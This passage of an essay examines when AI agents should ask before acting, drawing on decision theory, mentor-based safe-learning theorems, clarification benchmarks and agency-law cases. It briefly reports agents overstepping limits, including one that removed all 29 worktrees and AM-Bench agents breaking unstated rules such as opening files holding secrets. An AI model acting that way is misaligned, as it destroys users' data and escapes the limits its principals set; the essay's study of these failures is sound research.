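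Halpern and Leung therefore give each hypothesis a weight between 0 and 1, based on how well it fits the evidence, and multiply its regret by that weight. If every hypothesis has a weight of 1, the result is ordinary worst-case regret. As evidence builds up for one hypothesis, the rule approaches expected utility. If each reading of the Harbour request is a hypothesis and "keep it" has a weight of 0.1, deleting has a weighted regret of 102, so the assistant asks. At a weight of one in a million, the weighted regret is a tenth of a cent, so it doesn't ask. But the weights are still estimates, and an assistant that misjudges the evidence will get them wrong too.

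Another oddity of regret, which Halpern and Leung acknowledge, is that it depends on which actions are available, including ones the assistant would never choose. Suppose the assistant can't ask and can only archive the folder or compress it. Compressing is worth 17 dollars if the user wanted the folder deleted and 13 if they wanted it kept. Archiving has the smaller largest regret, 5 dollars compared with 7 for compressing, so the assistant archives the folder. If it could also delete the folder, archiving's largest regret would rise to 8 while compressing's stayed at 7, so it would compress the folder instead, even though the values of archiving and compressing hadn't changed. This is awkward for an assistant that makes a new list of actions for every request, because including an action it would never choose can change its decision.

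### Learning from a mentor

Calculating expected utility or regret requires a list of outcomes and their values. An assistant in an unfamiliar setting may have neither, and it can't learn by trial and error if a mistake would be permanent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can instead ask a mentor to show it what the mentor would do in its place.

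The agent handles T tasks in turn, and for each it either acts or asks the mentor. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, but the agent never sees that probability. Its chance of completing all the tasks without a catastrophe is the product of the individual probabilities. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe on each of 1,000 tasks has only a 37 per cent chance of doing so.

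The agent's regret, R, is the mentor's chance of getting through all T tasks safely minus the agent's own. This measure is stricter than the usual standard in learning theory, which requires only that the average loss per task shrink towards zero. An agent could meet that standard and still destroy folders forever, as long as it did so less and less often.

Their first theorem is discouraging. Take any agent that asks about a shrinking share of its tasks, so that the share tends to zero as T grows. There are settings in which this agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would be perfectly safe. In symbols:

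worst-case E[R] → 1 as T → ∞

The proof divides the possible tasks into many small groups, more than the agent will ever ask about. Knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent work out the right action in another. The agent has to guess in groups where it has never asked, and it is wrong a constant fraction of the time. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but there are so many that disaster becomes nearly certain. An assistant would be in this position if it managed folders for thousands of clients, each with an unrelated rule about what to keep.

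The second theorem says when the agent can do better. It needs two conditions:

- What the mentor did in one case must be nearly as safe in a similar case. The researchers call this local generalization. The loss of safety from borrowing the mentor's action can be at most L times the distance between the two cases, for some fixed number L.
- The mentor's way of deciding must belong to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn. For this the researchers use standard measures of complexity, the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension, one of which must be finite. With the VC dimension, the tasks also mustn't be too concentrated on a few hard cases.

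The first condition isn't enough alone, because the bad settings in the first theorem satisfy it as well.

When both hold, a fairly simple agent succeeds. It learns to predict the mentor's choices and usually follows its prediction. It also asks at random now and then, and it asks whenever the task is too far from any case in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. With tasks described by n numerical features, and leaving out constants, Plaut and colleagues prove that:

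- expected regret grows no faster than T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T, which falls to zero
- the expected number of questions grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × log T, so the share of tasks that need one also falls to zero

The share of tasks on which the agent asks questions can fall extremely slowly. Ignoring the logarithm as well, the second bound allows questions on about 10 per cent of a million tasks with one feature, and on 72 per cent with ten. The theorem shows that an agent can eventually become self-sufficient, but a real request has far more than ten relevant features, so the theorem gives a developer little reason to expect to see this happen.

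### When actions change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds ordinary usefulness as a goal. It also lets each action affect the situations the agent meets later, with no reset after a mistake.

They illustrate the difficulty with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that has tried neither can't tell them apart, but a mentor can show it which to take.

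The researchers measure regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and comparing their total rewards. Some earlier work judged an agent only on how well it acted in whatever situation it had reached. By that measure, an assistant that had destroyed the Harbour files would score perfectly if it then acted as well as possible with an empty folder. Under the 2025 definition, the loss of the files still counts towards its regret.

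Their main theorem says that the agent's average reward per step can approach the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. Both the total regret and the number of questions grow roughly as:

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The proof shows that if an agent's regret about catastrophe is at most R, its total shortfall in reward is at most (T + 1) × R. As R shrinks to zero, so does the shortfall per step. By the same rough estimate as before, an agent with ten features and a million steps would ask questions on about 53 per cent of the steps.

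The assumptions are much like those of the earlier paper. The mentor follows a fixed policy from a known, learnable family, and the mentor's actions have similar results in similar situations. The agent also has to see the whole situation and measure exactly how far it is from earlier ones, so in effect it needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody has built. The researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting the agent with a store of past examples could considerably reduce the number of questions it asks.

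### If the mentor makes mistakes

All these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 tasks safely, an agent with zero regret has the same chance. The 2024 paper allows for an imperfect mentor, but recommends one who is almost always safe for high-stakes applications. It suggests that without such a mentor, it may be better not to build the application. Most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through, so an ordinary user approving prompts would probably not be safe enough.

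A user who errs at random also violates the assumption of a fixed policy, because they may answer the same request differently on different days. Because the agent reuses what it learns, if the user mistakenly says "delete" about the Harbour folder, the agent has a precedent for deleting similar folders without asking.

*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) reports simulations of a related problem, in which a program learns partly from an expert's choices. When the expert's mistakes were random, the program still learned, though in the worst case the expert's data didn't help. When the expert was systematically misleading, the program could do worse than with no expert, because it settled on a false model of the world.

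A mentor can at least have an easier job than a user who approves commands. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which regards a reward of −L as possible. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor when its predicted value falls to −1 or below. If L is 1,000 and the agent otherwise expects the full reward, a 1-in-500 suspicion of permanent disaster is enough to make it hand over control.

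The mentor then only has to know something safe to do, whereas a person answering an approval prompt has to recognize every dangerous plan. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own planning won't be the first to trigger any sufficiently simple kind of event, so if no mentor ever wipes a disk, the agent shouldn't either. The guarantee no longer holds if a mentor does something unsafe, and the agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly.

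### How far to trust the numbers

Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposes that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confident the decision-maker should be in a probability before relying on it. He imagines a regional governor who approves a factory after experts put the chance of crop damage at no more than 1 in 100,000. The governor then rejects a plan to grow genetically modified maize, which has the same estimated chance of contaminating other crops but a thousand times as much to gain or lose. Hill argues that this is reasonable because the governor can believe the estimate and still not be confident enough in it for the larger decision.

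In Hill's model, a decision-maker uses a narrow range of probabilities when little is at stake and a wider one when the worst outcome is grave. In the version he studies most closely, the decision-maker picks the action whose lowest expected utility across that range is highest. If the folder had a backup, the Harbour assistant could use its single estimate of 0.999 and delete the folder. Without a backup, it might have to consider every probability from 0.8 to 0.999. Deleting could then be worth as little as −184 dollars and archiving about 12, while asking is worth 18, so the assistant would ask. Hill lets the width of the range depend on the decision-maker's caution, so a designer would still have to choose it.

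An assistant can therefore rely on its calculation when mistakes would do little harm and the user can reverse them. It should take the safer step when the loss from asking would exceed that step's largest regret, or when nobody suitable is available to answer.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study the case with no mentor. Their agent either carries out its usual policy, which could do unlimited harm, or safely abstains. They prove that an agent which always acts on its first task can have infinite expected regret in some settings. They also prove that if every task is far from anything familiar, no agent can learn safely, and the best it can do is abstain every time. Their algorithm acts only when a task is close enough to familiar ones. In this model the agent learns nothing from abstaining, but if an assistant archives a folder and tells the user, the user may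 correct it. The model also assumes that abstaining is always safe, but archiving isn't safe if the disk is full.

Before a permanent action, the assistant should ask an available user even when it calculates that acting at once is better. On average, asking leaves the Harbour user 98 cents worse off than deleting at once if the assistant's estimate of 0.999 is correct, but saves them 100 dollars if the true figure is 0.9. Asking is therefore the better policy if even 1 in 100 of the assistant's 0.999 estimates should have been 0.9. A designer could put such actions on a fixed list that always requires confirmation, provided the list is short enough that users keep reading the questions.

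## Measuring whether AI agents ask when they should

An agent can err by acting on a request it should have asked about, or by asking about one that was already clear. Suppose it handles 1,000 requests, of which 100 are too vague to act on safely. If it asks about 80 per cent of the vague requests and 10 per cent of the clear ones, it acts on 20 requests it should have asked about and asks 90 unnecessary questions.

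At 2 dollars each, the needless questions cost users 180 dollars. If each missed question leads to 10 dollars' worth of trouble, the misses cost 200 dollars, and the two faults matter about equally. If each miss destroys a folder worth 1,000 dollars, the misses cost 20,000 dollars and the needless questions hardly matter. As a formula:

average loss per request = v × m × L + (1 − v) × n × c

Here v is the share of requests that are vague, m is the share of vague requests the agent fails to ask about, and L is the average loss when it fails to ask. n is the share of clear requests it asks about, and c is the loss from asking a question.

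A fair test needs both vague and clear instructions, a penalty for asking, and stakes that vary. If every instruction is vague and asking carries no penalty, an agent can get a perfect score by always asking. *CLEAT* (2026) avoids this by also scoring agents on clear instructions. It reports that an agent trained to ask did so for 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, and judged correctly whether to ask for 83.95 per cent of all instructions. Other agents with similar asking rates differed substantially in accuracy. How often the agent asked needlessly can't be calculated from these two figures without knowing what share of the instructions were vague. If half were vague, it asked needlessly for roughly 18 per cent of the clear ones. If nine in ten were vague, it did so for roughly 31 per cent.

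A test that rewards only finishing has the opposite fault, because it penalizes an agent for stopping even when the user told it to. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users reworded web tasks. One user wanted to hire a freelancer but asked to confirm a fixed price before any offer went out. The agent drafted the offer and left it unsent, and the simulated user rated the result 5 out of 5. The automatic checker gave it zero because no offer had been sent. Rewording lowered the score on 343 runs of tasks that required an action, and in 138 of those the agent had correctly stopped where the user asked it to.

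Most tests also treat a vague request as one that calls for a question, which isn't always right. If asking about the Harbour folder cost more than 8 dollars, the assistant should archive it without asking, but a test of this kind would record a missed question. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that write research reports, makes finer distinctions, separating agents that ask from those that state an assumption and carry on and those that show no sign of noticing the missing details. Stating an assumption often makes sense for a report, since the reader can object and have it redone, but it doesn't help if the agent then permanently deletes a folder.

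### Value of information against tuned rules

Dong and colleagues penalized agents for every question and varied the reward for success. Besides the animal and diagnosis games, they tested agents on flight and shopping tasks. In the flight task, the agent predicted which of three new flights a user would prefer. In the shopping task, they removed details from the instructions, so "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt". GPT-4o then scored each purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the product the user wanted.

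They ran the tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the value-of-information method with four simpler ones:

- never asking
- asking a fixed number of questions
- telling the model to ask if it didn't feel confident enough to act
- asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold

Dong and colleagues tried a range of settings for the fixed number and the threshold, and used whichever scored best. This favors those alternatives, because a developer would have to choose the setting in advance. They report that their own method still matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

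Their results for Gemini on the combined guessing games show where it fell short:

| Cost of a question | Value of information | Best alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (ask until 90% confident) | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (ask five questions) | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) | −0.90 |
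| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) | −0.96 |

The best alternative changes from row to row, which supports the argument against fixed thresholds. But the method loses once the penalty for asking is high. Wrong guesses deduct nothing in these games, so only the penalty for asking can push a score below zero. At a penalty of 0.20, the agent lost more points by asking questions than it gained from the answers.

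The agent asks only if it expects the answer to be worth more than the burden of the question, so if its estimates are accurate, asking shouldn't leave the user worse off on average. When it does, the most likely explanation, apart from bad luck, is that the model overestimated how much it would learn. That error is hard to see when questions are only a slight burden, and it does the most harm to a busy user.

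The guessing games also contain no clear requests. A player who asks nothing has almost no chance of naming the right animal, so the games can show whether an agent keeps asking for too long, but not whether it asks needless questions about a request that was clear from the start. Because Dong and colleagues supplied the possible questions, the results measure how well an agent decides when to ask, but not whether it can think of a good question.

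### REVOIR in the kitchen and on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a text simulation of a household with more than 230 objects. The agent gets a task, such as making an omelet, from a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences the agent satisfies.

REVOIR satisfied 59 per cent of preferences for the kinds of user described to it and 56 per cent for new kinds. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the descriptions of other users, REVOIR satisfied about half the preferences, roughly the same share as an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

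With the descriptions, REVOIR beat the agent that always asked by about 6 points. Better judgment about when to ask can't easily explain this, since an agent that always asks rarely misses a question it should ask. Some of the advantage probably comes from how REVOIR tracks the user's likely preferences and from the descriptions themselves. The penalty for each question was also small because the rival methods didn't account for it. It was 0.0005, where a perfect result earns 1, so a hundred questions would have deducted only 0.05. The test therefore shows that REVOIR needs few questions to do well, but provides little evidence of how it behaves when the penalty is large.

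The second test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 factual questions that each have several reasonable readings. A language model graded the final answers from 0 to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with an agent that asked until its uncertainty, or entropy, fell to a set level, and with one that weighed information gain against the cost of asking. They treat the second as a stand-in for other methods that choose questions by information gain, a measure they say Grand and colleagues also use in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025). With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

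| Method | Average questions | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ask until entropy is low | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Information gain, small word budget | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Information gain, best budget | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| REVOIR, small word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, best budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Agent shown the right answer | 0 | 0.619 |

An agent that knows the right answer scores only 0.125 higher than one that answers immediately. With about two questions, REVOIR gains a third of that and the information-gain agent gains a quarter. The entropy rule asks twice as many questions and gains less than either. REVOIR's next three or four questions add only 0.016, so a user who values their time would probably prefer that it ask only about two.

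The highest score, 0.564, came from an agent that generated 20 possible responses, took a majority vote on whether to ask and then picked the best one, but it needed far more computing than REVOIR. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini, the entropy and information-gain agents came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The evidence that REVOIR asks fewer questions is stronger than the evidence for its small lead in correctness. People who checked 57 of the automatic grades agreed with 41.

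Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested an ordinary agent, with no explicit calculation, and varied how much reasoning GPT-5.4 mini did before each step. At any setting above "low", it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't improve consistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers think the models spend the extra effort composing a better answer instead of considering whether they need more information. A developer therefore can't count on a higher reasoning setting to make an agent ask when it should.

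### Agents that use files and tools

The tests so far involve games, cooking and trivia. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared directory or reporting on a website's access log. They wrote one complete version of each task and six in which the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the limits on what the agent may do were unclear or missing. They ran each of five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), with three attempts at each version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

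When the task was complete, agents finished it within the user's limits 76.5 per cent of the time. The other versions went much worse:

| What was wrong with the request | Agent asked | Agent finished | Finished within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal unclear | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context unclear | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
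| Limits unclear | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Agents asked least about their limits. An agent that hasn't been told its goal soon gets stuck, but one that hasn't been told its limits can finish the job without noticing a problem. Gaubert's agent was in a similar position when it removed all 29 worktrees.

The zero in the last row partly reflects strict scoring, which counts violations of rules that nobody had told the agent about. But some of those rules forbade opening files that contained passwords or other secrets, and a careful employee might have checked first.

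Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by assuming that an agent that asked would then do as well as it did on the complete task. On that assumption, success with a missing goal rises from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent. With missing limits, it rises only from zero to 3.2 per cent, because agents asked in fewer than one run in twenty, although answers would have led to success in about 65 per cent of the runs in which they did ask.

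An agent that leaves a task unfinished has not necessarily stopped to ask. For one combination of model and harness, 112 runs with a missing goal ended unfinished but within the limits, and the agent asked a question in only 55 of them.

How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6 per cent of runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three. NullClaw's rate was also 6.3 percentage points above the others' average when the task was complete, so some of the extra questions were needless. The model DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47 per cent of runs in NullClaw and in 3 per cent in a harness called OpenClaw.

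Other tests examine what agents ask about and how they ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses 700 incomplete software tasks, with a simulated user who answers questions before the agent starts coding. The researchers estimate how much each type of information helps the agent succeed and examine what makes a question answerable. They also note that needless questions take up the user's time, and that irrelevant answers can clutter the material the agent works from and cancel out what it learned. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes two more tests. On LHAW, which has 285 incomplete versions of long tasks, models differed widely in how they approached asking. HiL-Bench deducts points both for asking too much and for failing to turn to a person when necessary.

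### Agents that browse the web

Li and colleagues gave nine models 74 web tasks. Half asked for information from live websites, and the rest required an action, such as booking a stay, on a copy of a real site. Each model received every task once in its original, complete wording and four times as reworded by different simulated users, who might leave something out or add a condition. On the action tasks, the models asked at least one question this often:

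| Model | Original request | Reworded request | Share of all its questions aimed at an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.8% | 49.3% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.0% | 53.5% | 15% |
| MiniMax M3 | 25.0% | 40.3% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.7% | 31.2% | 42% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 13.9% | 27.1% | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 8.3% | 22.9% | 36% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 8.3% | 16.7% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 33% |
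| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 33% |

The original requests included everything the agent needed, so the first column is a rough measure of needless questions. It is an upper estimate, because some questions may have been sensible confirmations before a purchase or booking. The second column doesn't directly measure missed questions, because a reworded request may still include everything the agent needs.

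All nine models asked more often when the request was reworded, so their asking depends at least partly on the request. But the models that asked most about reworded requests also asked most about complete ones. A buyer who chose an agent only for its high asking rate would get a more cautious agent, but also one that interrupted more often when the request was complete.

Only 24 per cent of the 609 questions concerned something the user had left out. Fifty-three per cent concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. The models also asked much less on information tasks, where users left out more. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked in more than 5 per cent of those runs. Asking less on these tasks makes some sense given the lower stakes, since a user can reject a poor answer more easily than undo a wrong booking.

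Missed questions caused only a minority of the failures. In 17 per cent of the 1,230 runs where rewording lowered the score, the agent lost points only on requirements that the user had never mentioned. In 60 per cent, it attempted what the user had asked for but got something wrong.

To see whether asking more questions would help, Li and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one before acting. Its average score on reworded requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could be due to chance. On the original action tasks, its score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. The agent failed five tasks it had completed before and completed one it had previously failed.

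### When the user is simulated

The forced questions did harm because the simulated user, another language model, answered some of them with conditions that weren't in the task, and the agent followed them. In one booking task, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users chose 2025 or 2026, but the site had data only for 2024, so every attempt failed. The agent that received the original request succeeded without asking.

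In the main experiment, 78 per cent of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9 per cent contradicted it. Real users also think of new conditions when asked a question, and a good agent should follow those conditions. But the checker scored every run against the original task, so the experiment doesn't show that forced questions would hurt real users. It does show that requiring a question won't by itself make an agent ask a useful one.

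Dong and colleagues also rely on simulated users, as do Nguyen-Hien and colleagues. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had their simulator's decisions to accept or correct answers checked by people, who agreed with 72 of 89. That supports the results on corrections, but it doesn't show that people would answer the agent's questions as patiently or accurately as the simulator does.

Li and colleagues cite a study in which 451 people took the place of the simulated customers in an existing benchmark. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. If that holds elsewhere, simulated users make requests that are too clear and give answers that are too helpful. The first makes an agent's questions look less valuable than they are and the second makes them look more valuable, so researchers would need to test real people to tell which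 way the error goes.

### Judging a particular product

A model's score is a poor guide to how a product built on it will behave, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's rates of 47 and 3 per cent show. An evaluator should test the product as sold, with its own harness and default settings, and repeat the test after a major update.

The most informative test gives the agent the same task twice, once complete and once with a single fact removed. If the agent asks only when the fact is missing, it has detected the gap. Each pair also needs several runs, because whether an agent asks may vary from run to run as much as whether it succeeds. In *AM-Bench*, agents in the Codex harness succeeded at least once in three attempts on 36 per cent of the incomplete tasks, but in all three attempts on only 10 per cent.

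Small samples allow only rough comparisons. The web test had 36 action tasks, and the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the original requests is a single task. Grok 4.6 asked no needless questions there, but an agent that asks needlessly on 8 per cent of tasks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of asking none in 36 tasks.

The evaluator must also know what share of users' requests are vague. If an agent asks about 80 per cent of vague requests and 10 per cent of clear ones, more than half its questions are needless when one request in ten is vague, but only one question in nine is needless when half the requests are vague. A company can estimate this share from its own records, which also show how often the agent asks, but not how users would have answered questions it didn't ask.

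An average over many tasks also gives a permanent deletion the same weight as a choice of font. Fewer than 1 per cent of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample were irreversible, so a test built from everyday work may contain hardly any. An evaluator who cares about irreversible losses should test these actions separately, and include gaps in what the user has permitted, which agents in *AM-Bench* seldom asked about.

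With those precautions, scores can show that one product fails to ask necessary questions more often than another on the same requests, or that it regularly overlooks a certain kind of missing information. They can't show whether an agent should have asked a particular user about a particular folder, because that depends on what the agent knew at the time, what the user stood to lose and whether the user was there to answer.

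## What agency law requires when instructions are unclear

Long before software existed, courts developed rules in agency law for deciding who pays when an instruction is misread. In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and can bind the principal in dealings with outsiders. Auctioneers and business managers are examples, and so are banks when they make payments for customers. "Agent" has a narrower meaning in law than in computer science, and lawyers disagree about how far the rules can extend to software.

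### What an agent has authority to do

An agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct call for, and anything "necessary or incidental" to what the principal is trying to achieve, given a reasonable understanding of the principal's instructions. This definition comes from section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a free law textbook, reproduces the definition and gives the example of a driver taking a package across the country, who may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf but not a gaming system.

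An agent's authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal when deciding what to do, so what the agent knows then matters more than the outcome. If the agent knows what the principal means by certain words, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent must interpret them as a reasonable person in the same position would, considering the context, any circumstances the agent has notice of, and the agent's fiduciary duty of loyalty to the principal.

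Suppose the Harbour user has said "clean up" about five earlier projects and wanted the folder archived each time. If the assistant has those messages and treats them as showing what the user means, that meaning governs, even though nine in ten other users would want the folder deleted. An assistant that calculates probabilities should reach much the same answer, because five consistent examples from this user are better evidence than other users' habits.

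Section 2.02 doesn't mention asking the principal what an instruction means. Its reference to fiduciary duty comes closest. A loyal person who sees two possible readings of an instruction, one of which would destroy the principal's files, has reason to prefer the other or to ask.

DeMott (2015), who was the reporter responsible for drafting the Restatement, explains the thinking behind this in *Defining agency and its scope* by describing an agent as an extension of the principal. An agent must work out what the principal would wish at the time of acting, whereas some others who act for people, such as trustees, must decide what would be best for them. The principal can also send the agent new instructions at any point. The machine in an assistance game has a similar task, but it tries to do as well as possible, while an agent's interpretation only has to be reasonable.

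### A reasonable reading that turns out wrong

In *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n* (1935), the Supreme Court of Colorado had to decide who bears the loss when an agent reasonably misunderstands the principal. A Wyoming lender had approved a $3,000 loan on a property in Colorado and relied on B. T. Smith, who ran a local company, to use part of the money to pay the taxes owed.

The lender's letters were muddled. One required the borrower to pay about 500 dollars in "City improvement taxes", but her application listed 525.61 dollars in unpaid taxes and, separately, 436.70 dollars for paving and a storm sewer. Smith paid 557.96 dollars, which cleared the overdue taxes but covered only the current installments for the paving and the sewer. After the borrower defaulted, the lender sued Smith and his company for 427.62 dollars, claiming he hadn't followed its instructions.

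The court found the instructions ambiguous and Smith's reading reasonable, and ordered judgment in his favor. It quoted the first Restatement, under which an agent isn't liable for following a "reasonable but erroneous interpretation" of ambiguous orders, so the principal bears the loss.

Smith had written to the lender that he would pay all the unpaid taxes and the assessments falling due in 1931, and had told its Denver agent much the same. The lender never corrected him. His reading of the instructions also fitted local practice, since paying installments before they fell due would have been unusual.

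In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the High Court of Australia also gave weight to silence. The document appointing the agents could reasonably be read as allowing them to make provisional contracts, which would stand unless the principals objected. If the principals failed to object within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that they had agreed. Both cases support having an assistant state how it reads an unclear instruction and leave time for an objection, provided the user is likely to have seen the message.

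On its own, however, the rule that protected Smith suits the Harbour folder badly. If 90 users in 100 mean deletion when they say "clean up", a court might accept that deletion was a reasonable reading. Under this rule, the company behind the assistant would then owe nothing to the other ten. Yet even if the reading was reasonable, it was unreasonable to act on it without asking, because asking all hundred users would have burdened them far less than the deletions harmed those ten.

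### When the agent has to ask

English courts also protect an agent who honestly and reasonably misreads an instruction. An early authority is the House of Lords' *Ireland v Livingston*, decided in 1872, when that body was the country's highest court. More than a century later, Lord Justice Robert Goff added a qualification in the Court of Appeal's *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a dispute over a letter of credit for a cargo of cloves. (A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents.)

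Goff accepted that an agent would normally expect to act on instructions without asking further questions. But if the ambiguity was "patent on the face of the document", he thought it might well be right for the agent to seek clarification first, "if time permits". He added that modern communications strengthened the case for asking. An AI assistant can ask even more easily when its user is at the keyboard.

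Goff put this tentatively, but it now counts as a ground of liability. *Philipp v Barclays Bank, the Quincecare duty and APP fraud*, a note from the London barristers' group 39 Essex Chambers, explains that a bank may be liable if it fails to clarify "objectively" ambiguous instructions, and cites a 2001 case that applied Goff's remark. The objective test matters for an overconfident assistant because a reasonable reader may find an instruction ambiguous even when the assistant gives deletion a probability of 0.999.

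Under the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), a bank must use reasonable care and skill wherever the customer's instruction is unclear or leaves open how to carry it out. A bank that acts on a patently ambiguous order without clarifying it breaches this duty and acts outside its authority, so it can't charge the payment to the customer's account.

When a bank pays out without authority after ignoring signs of fraud, a customer who only wants the payment back doesn't have to prove that an inquiry would have prevented the loss. Correcting an account can't restore a permanently deleted folder, so the Harbour user would have to claim damages and would probably need to show that asking first would have saved the files.

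An agent may also need to ask about an instruction that looks clear. In a 1926 case, a customer named Hilton sent Westminster Bank a telegram to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. Three appeal judges held that the bank was "on inquiry", meaning that the circumstances should have prompted it to check. On a further appeal, the law lords decided that the bank hadn't breached this duty, though they didn't question the duty itself. Senior judges disagreed when they applied the rule to the same telegram, so a designer can't expect to turn it into a precise instruction for software.

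Judges have given only a rough idea of how strong the doubt must be. In a case about a solicitor who gambled with money from his firm's client account, Lord Justice Parker asked whether a reasonable banker would have seen "a serious or real possibility, albeit not amounting to a probability" of fraud. That puts the threshold below 50 per cent. If a court used the same standard for unclear instructions, a 10 per cent chance that the user wanted the files kept could well be enough. The trial judge in the gambling case had accepted that mere unease isn't enough, and that a bank needn't act as "an amateur detective".

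### When the instruction is clear

Fiona Philipp's claim against Barclays failed because her instructions were clear. In 2018, a fraudster posing as an official investigator tricked her and her husband into sending £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays telephoned her before each of the two payments, and she confirmed both. She argued that the bank shouldn't have carried out her instructions if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. The UK Supreme Court held that when a customer personally gives a clear and valid instruction, the bank must normally carry it out promptly, whether or not the payment is wise.

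The decision model can favour asking even when an instruction is clear. A user who writes "permanently delete the Harbour folder" may have confused it with another project. If such mistakes are common enough and a question would reveal them, the question is worth asking. But it would have to give the user new information, such as a list of recent files. Confirmation alone did not reveal the fraud to Philipp, who confirmed both payments because she still believed the fraudster's story.

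An agent may have to hold back if it knows something important that the principal doesn't. In a 1978 Australian case, Justice McGarvie gave the example of a carrier who is told to leave goods on a factory's loading platform and arrives to find the factory on fire. He held that a bank shouldn't follow an order if a reasonable banker with the bank's knowledge would realize that the customer wouldn't want it carried out. The UK Supreme Court discussed this test without deciding whether it was correct. The test would fit an assistant that has discovered a nightly program that reads its data from the Harbour folder. The user's instruction is clear, but the user doesn't know that deleting the folder would break the program.

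The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Grains and Industrial Products Trading Pte Ltd v Bank of India* (2016) supports a related duty to keep the principal informed. Indian Bank had nominated Bank of India to receive documents under a letter of credit for nearly 10 million dollars. Bank of India held the documents for more than a month, until after the letter of credit had expired. Two of the three judges found that Bank of India had become Indian Bank's agent, with duties to forward the documents promptly and to tell Indian Bank about matters of concern. The third judge took a different view of the relationship and considered these findings unnecessary to the result.

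The dispute was about delay and liability for payment, so the case adds little about when an agent must clarify an instruction, but its duty to inform is useful by analogy. An assistant should tell the user about the nightly program and, if it archives the folder, report that too, so that a user who wanted deletion can say so.

### How the cases compare with the calculation

Most of the quantities in the decision model have a counterpart in these cases:

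| In the calculation | In the cases |
|---|---|
| Belief spread over several intents | Ambiguity that a reasonable reader would notice |
| Low cost of asking | Time to ask and an easy way to reach the principal |
| Large loss from a wrong action | The amount involved, as a factor in reasonable care |
| A safer step | Reasonable care in choosing a method |
| A chance for the user to object | The principal's silence after learning the agent's reading |

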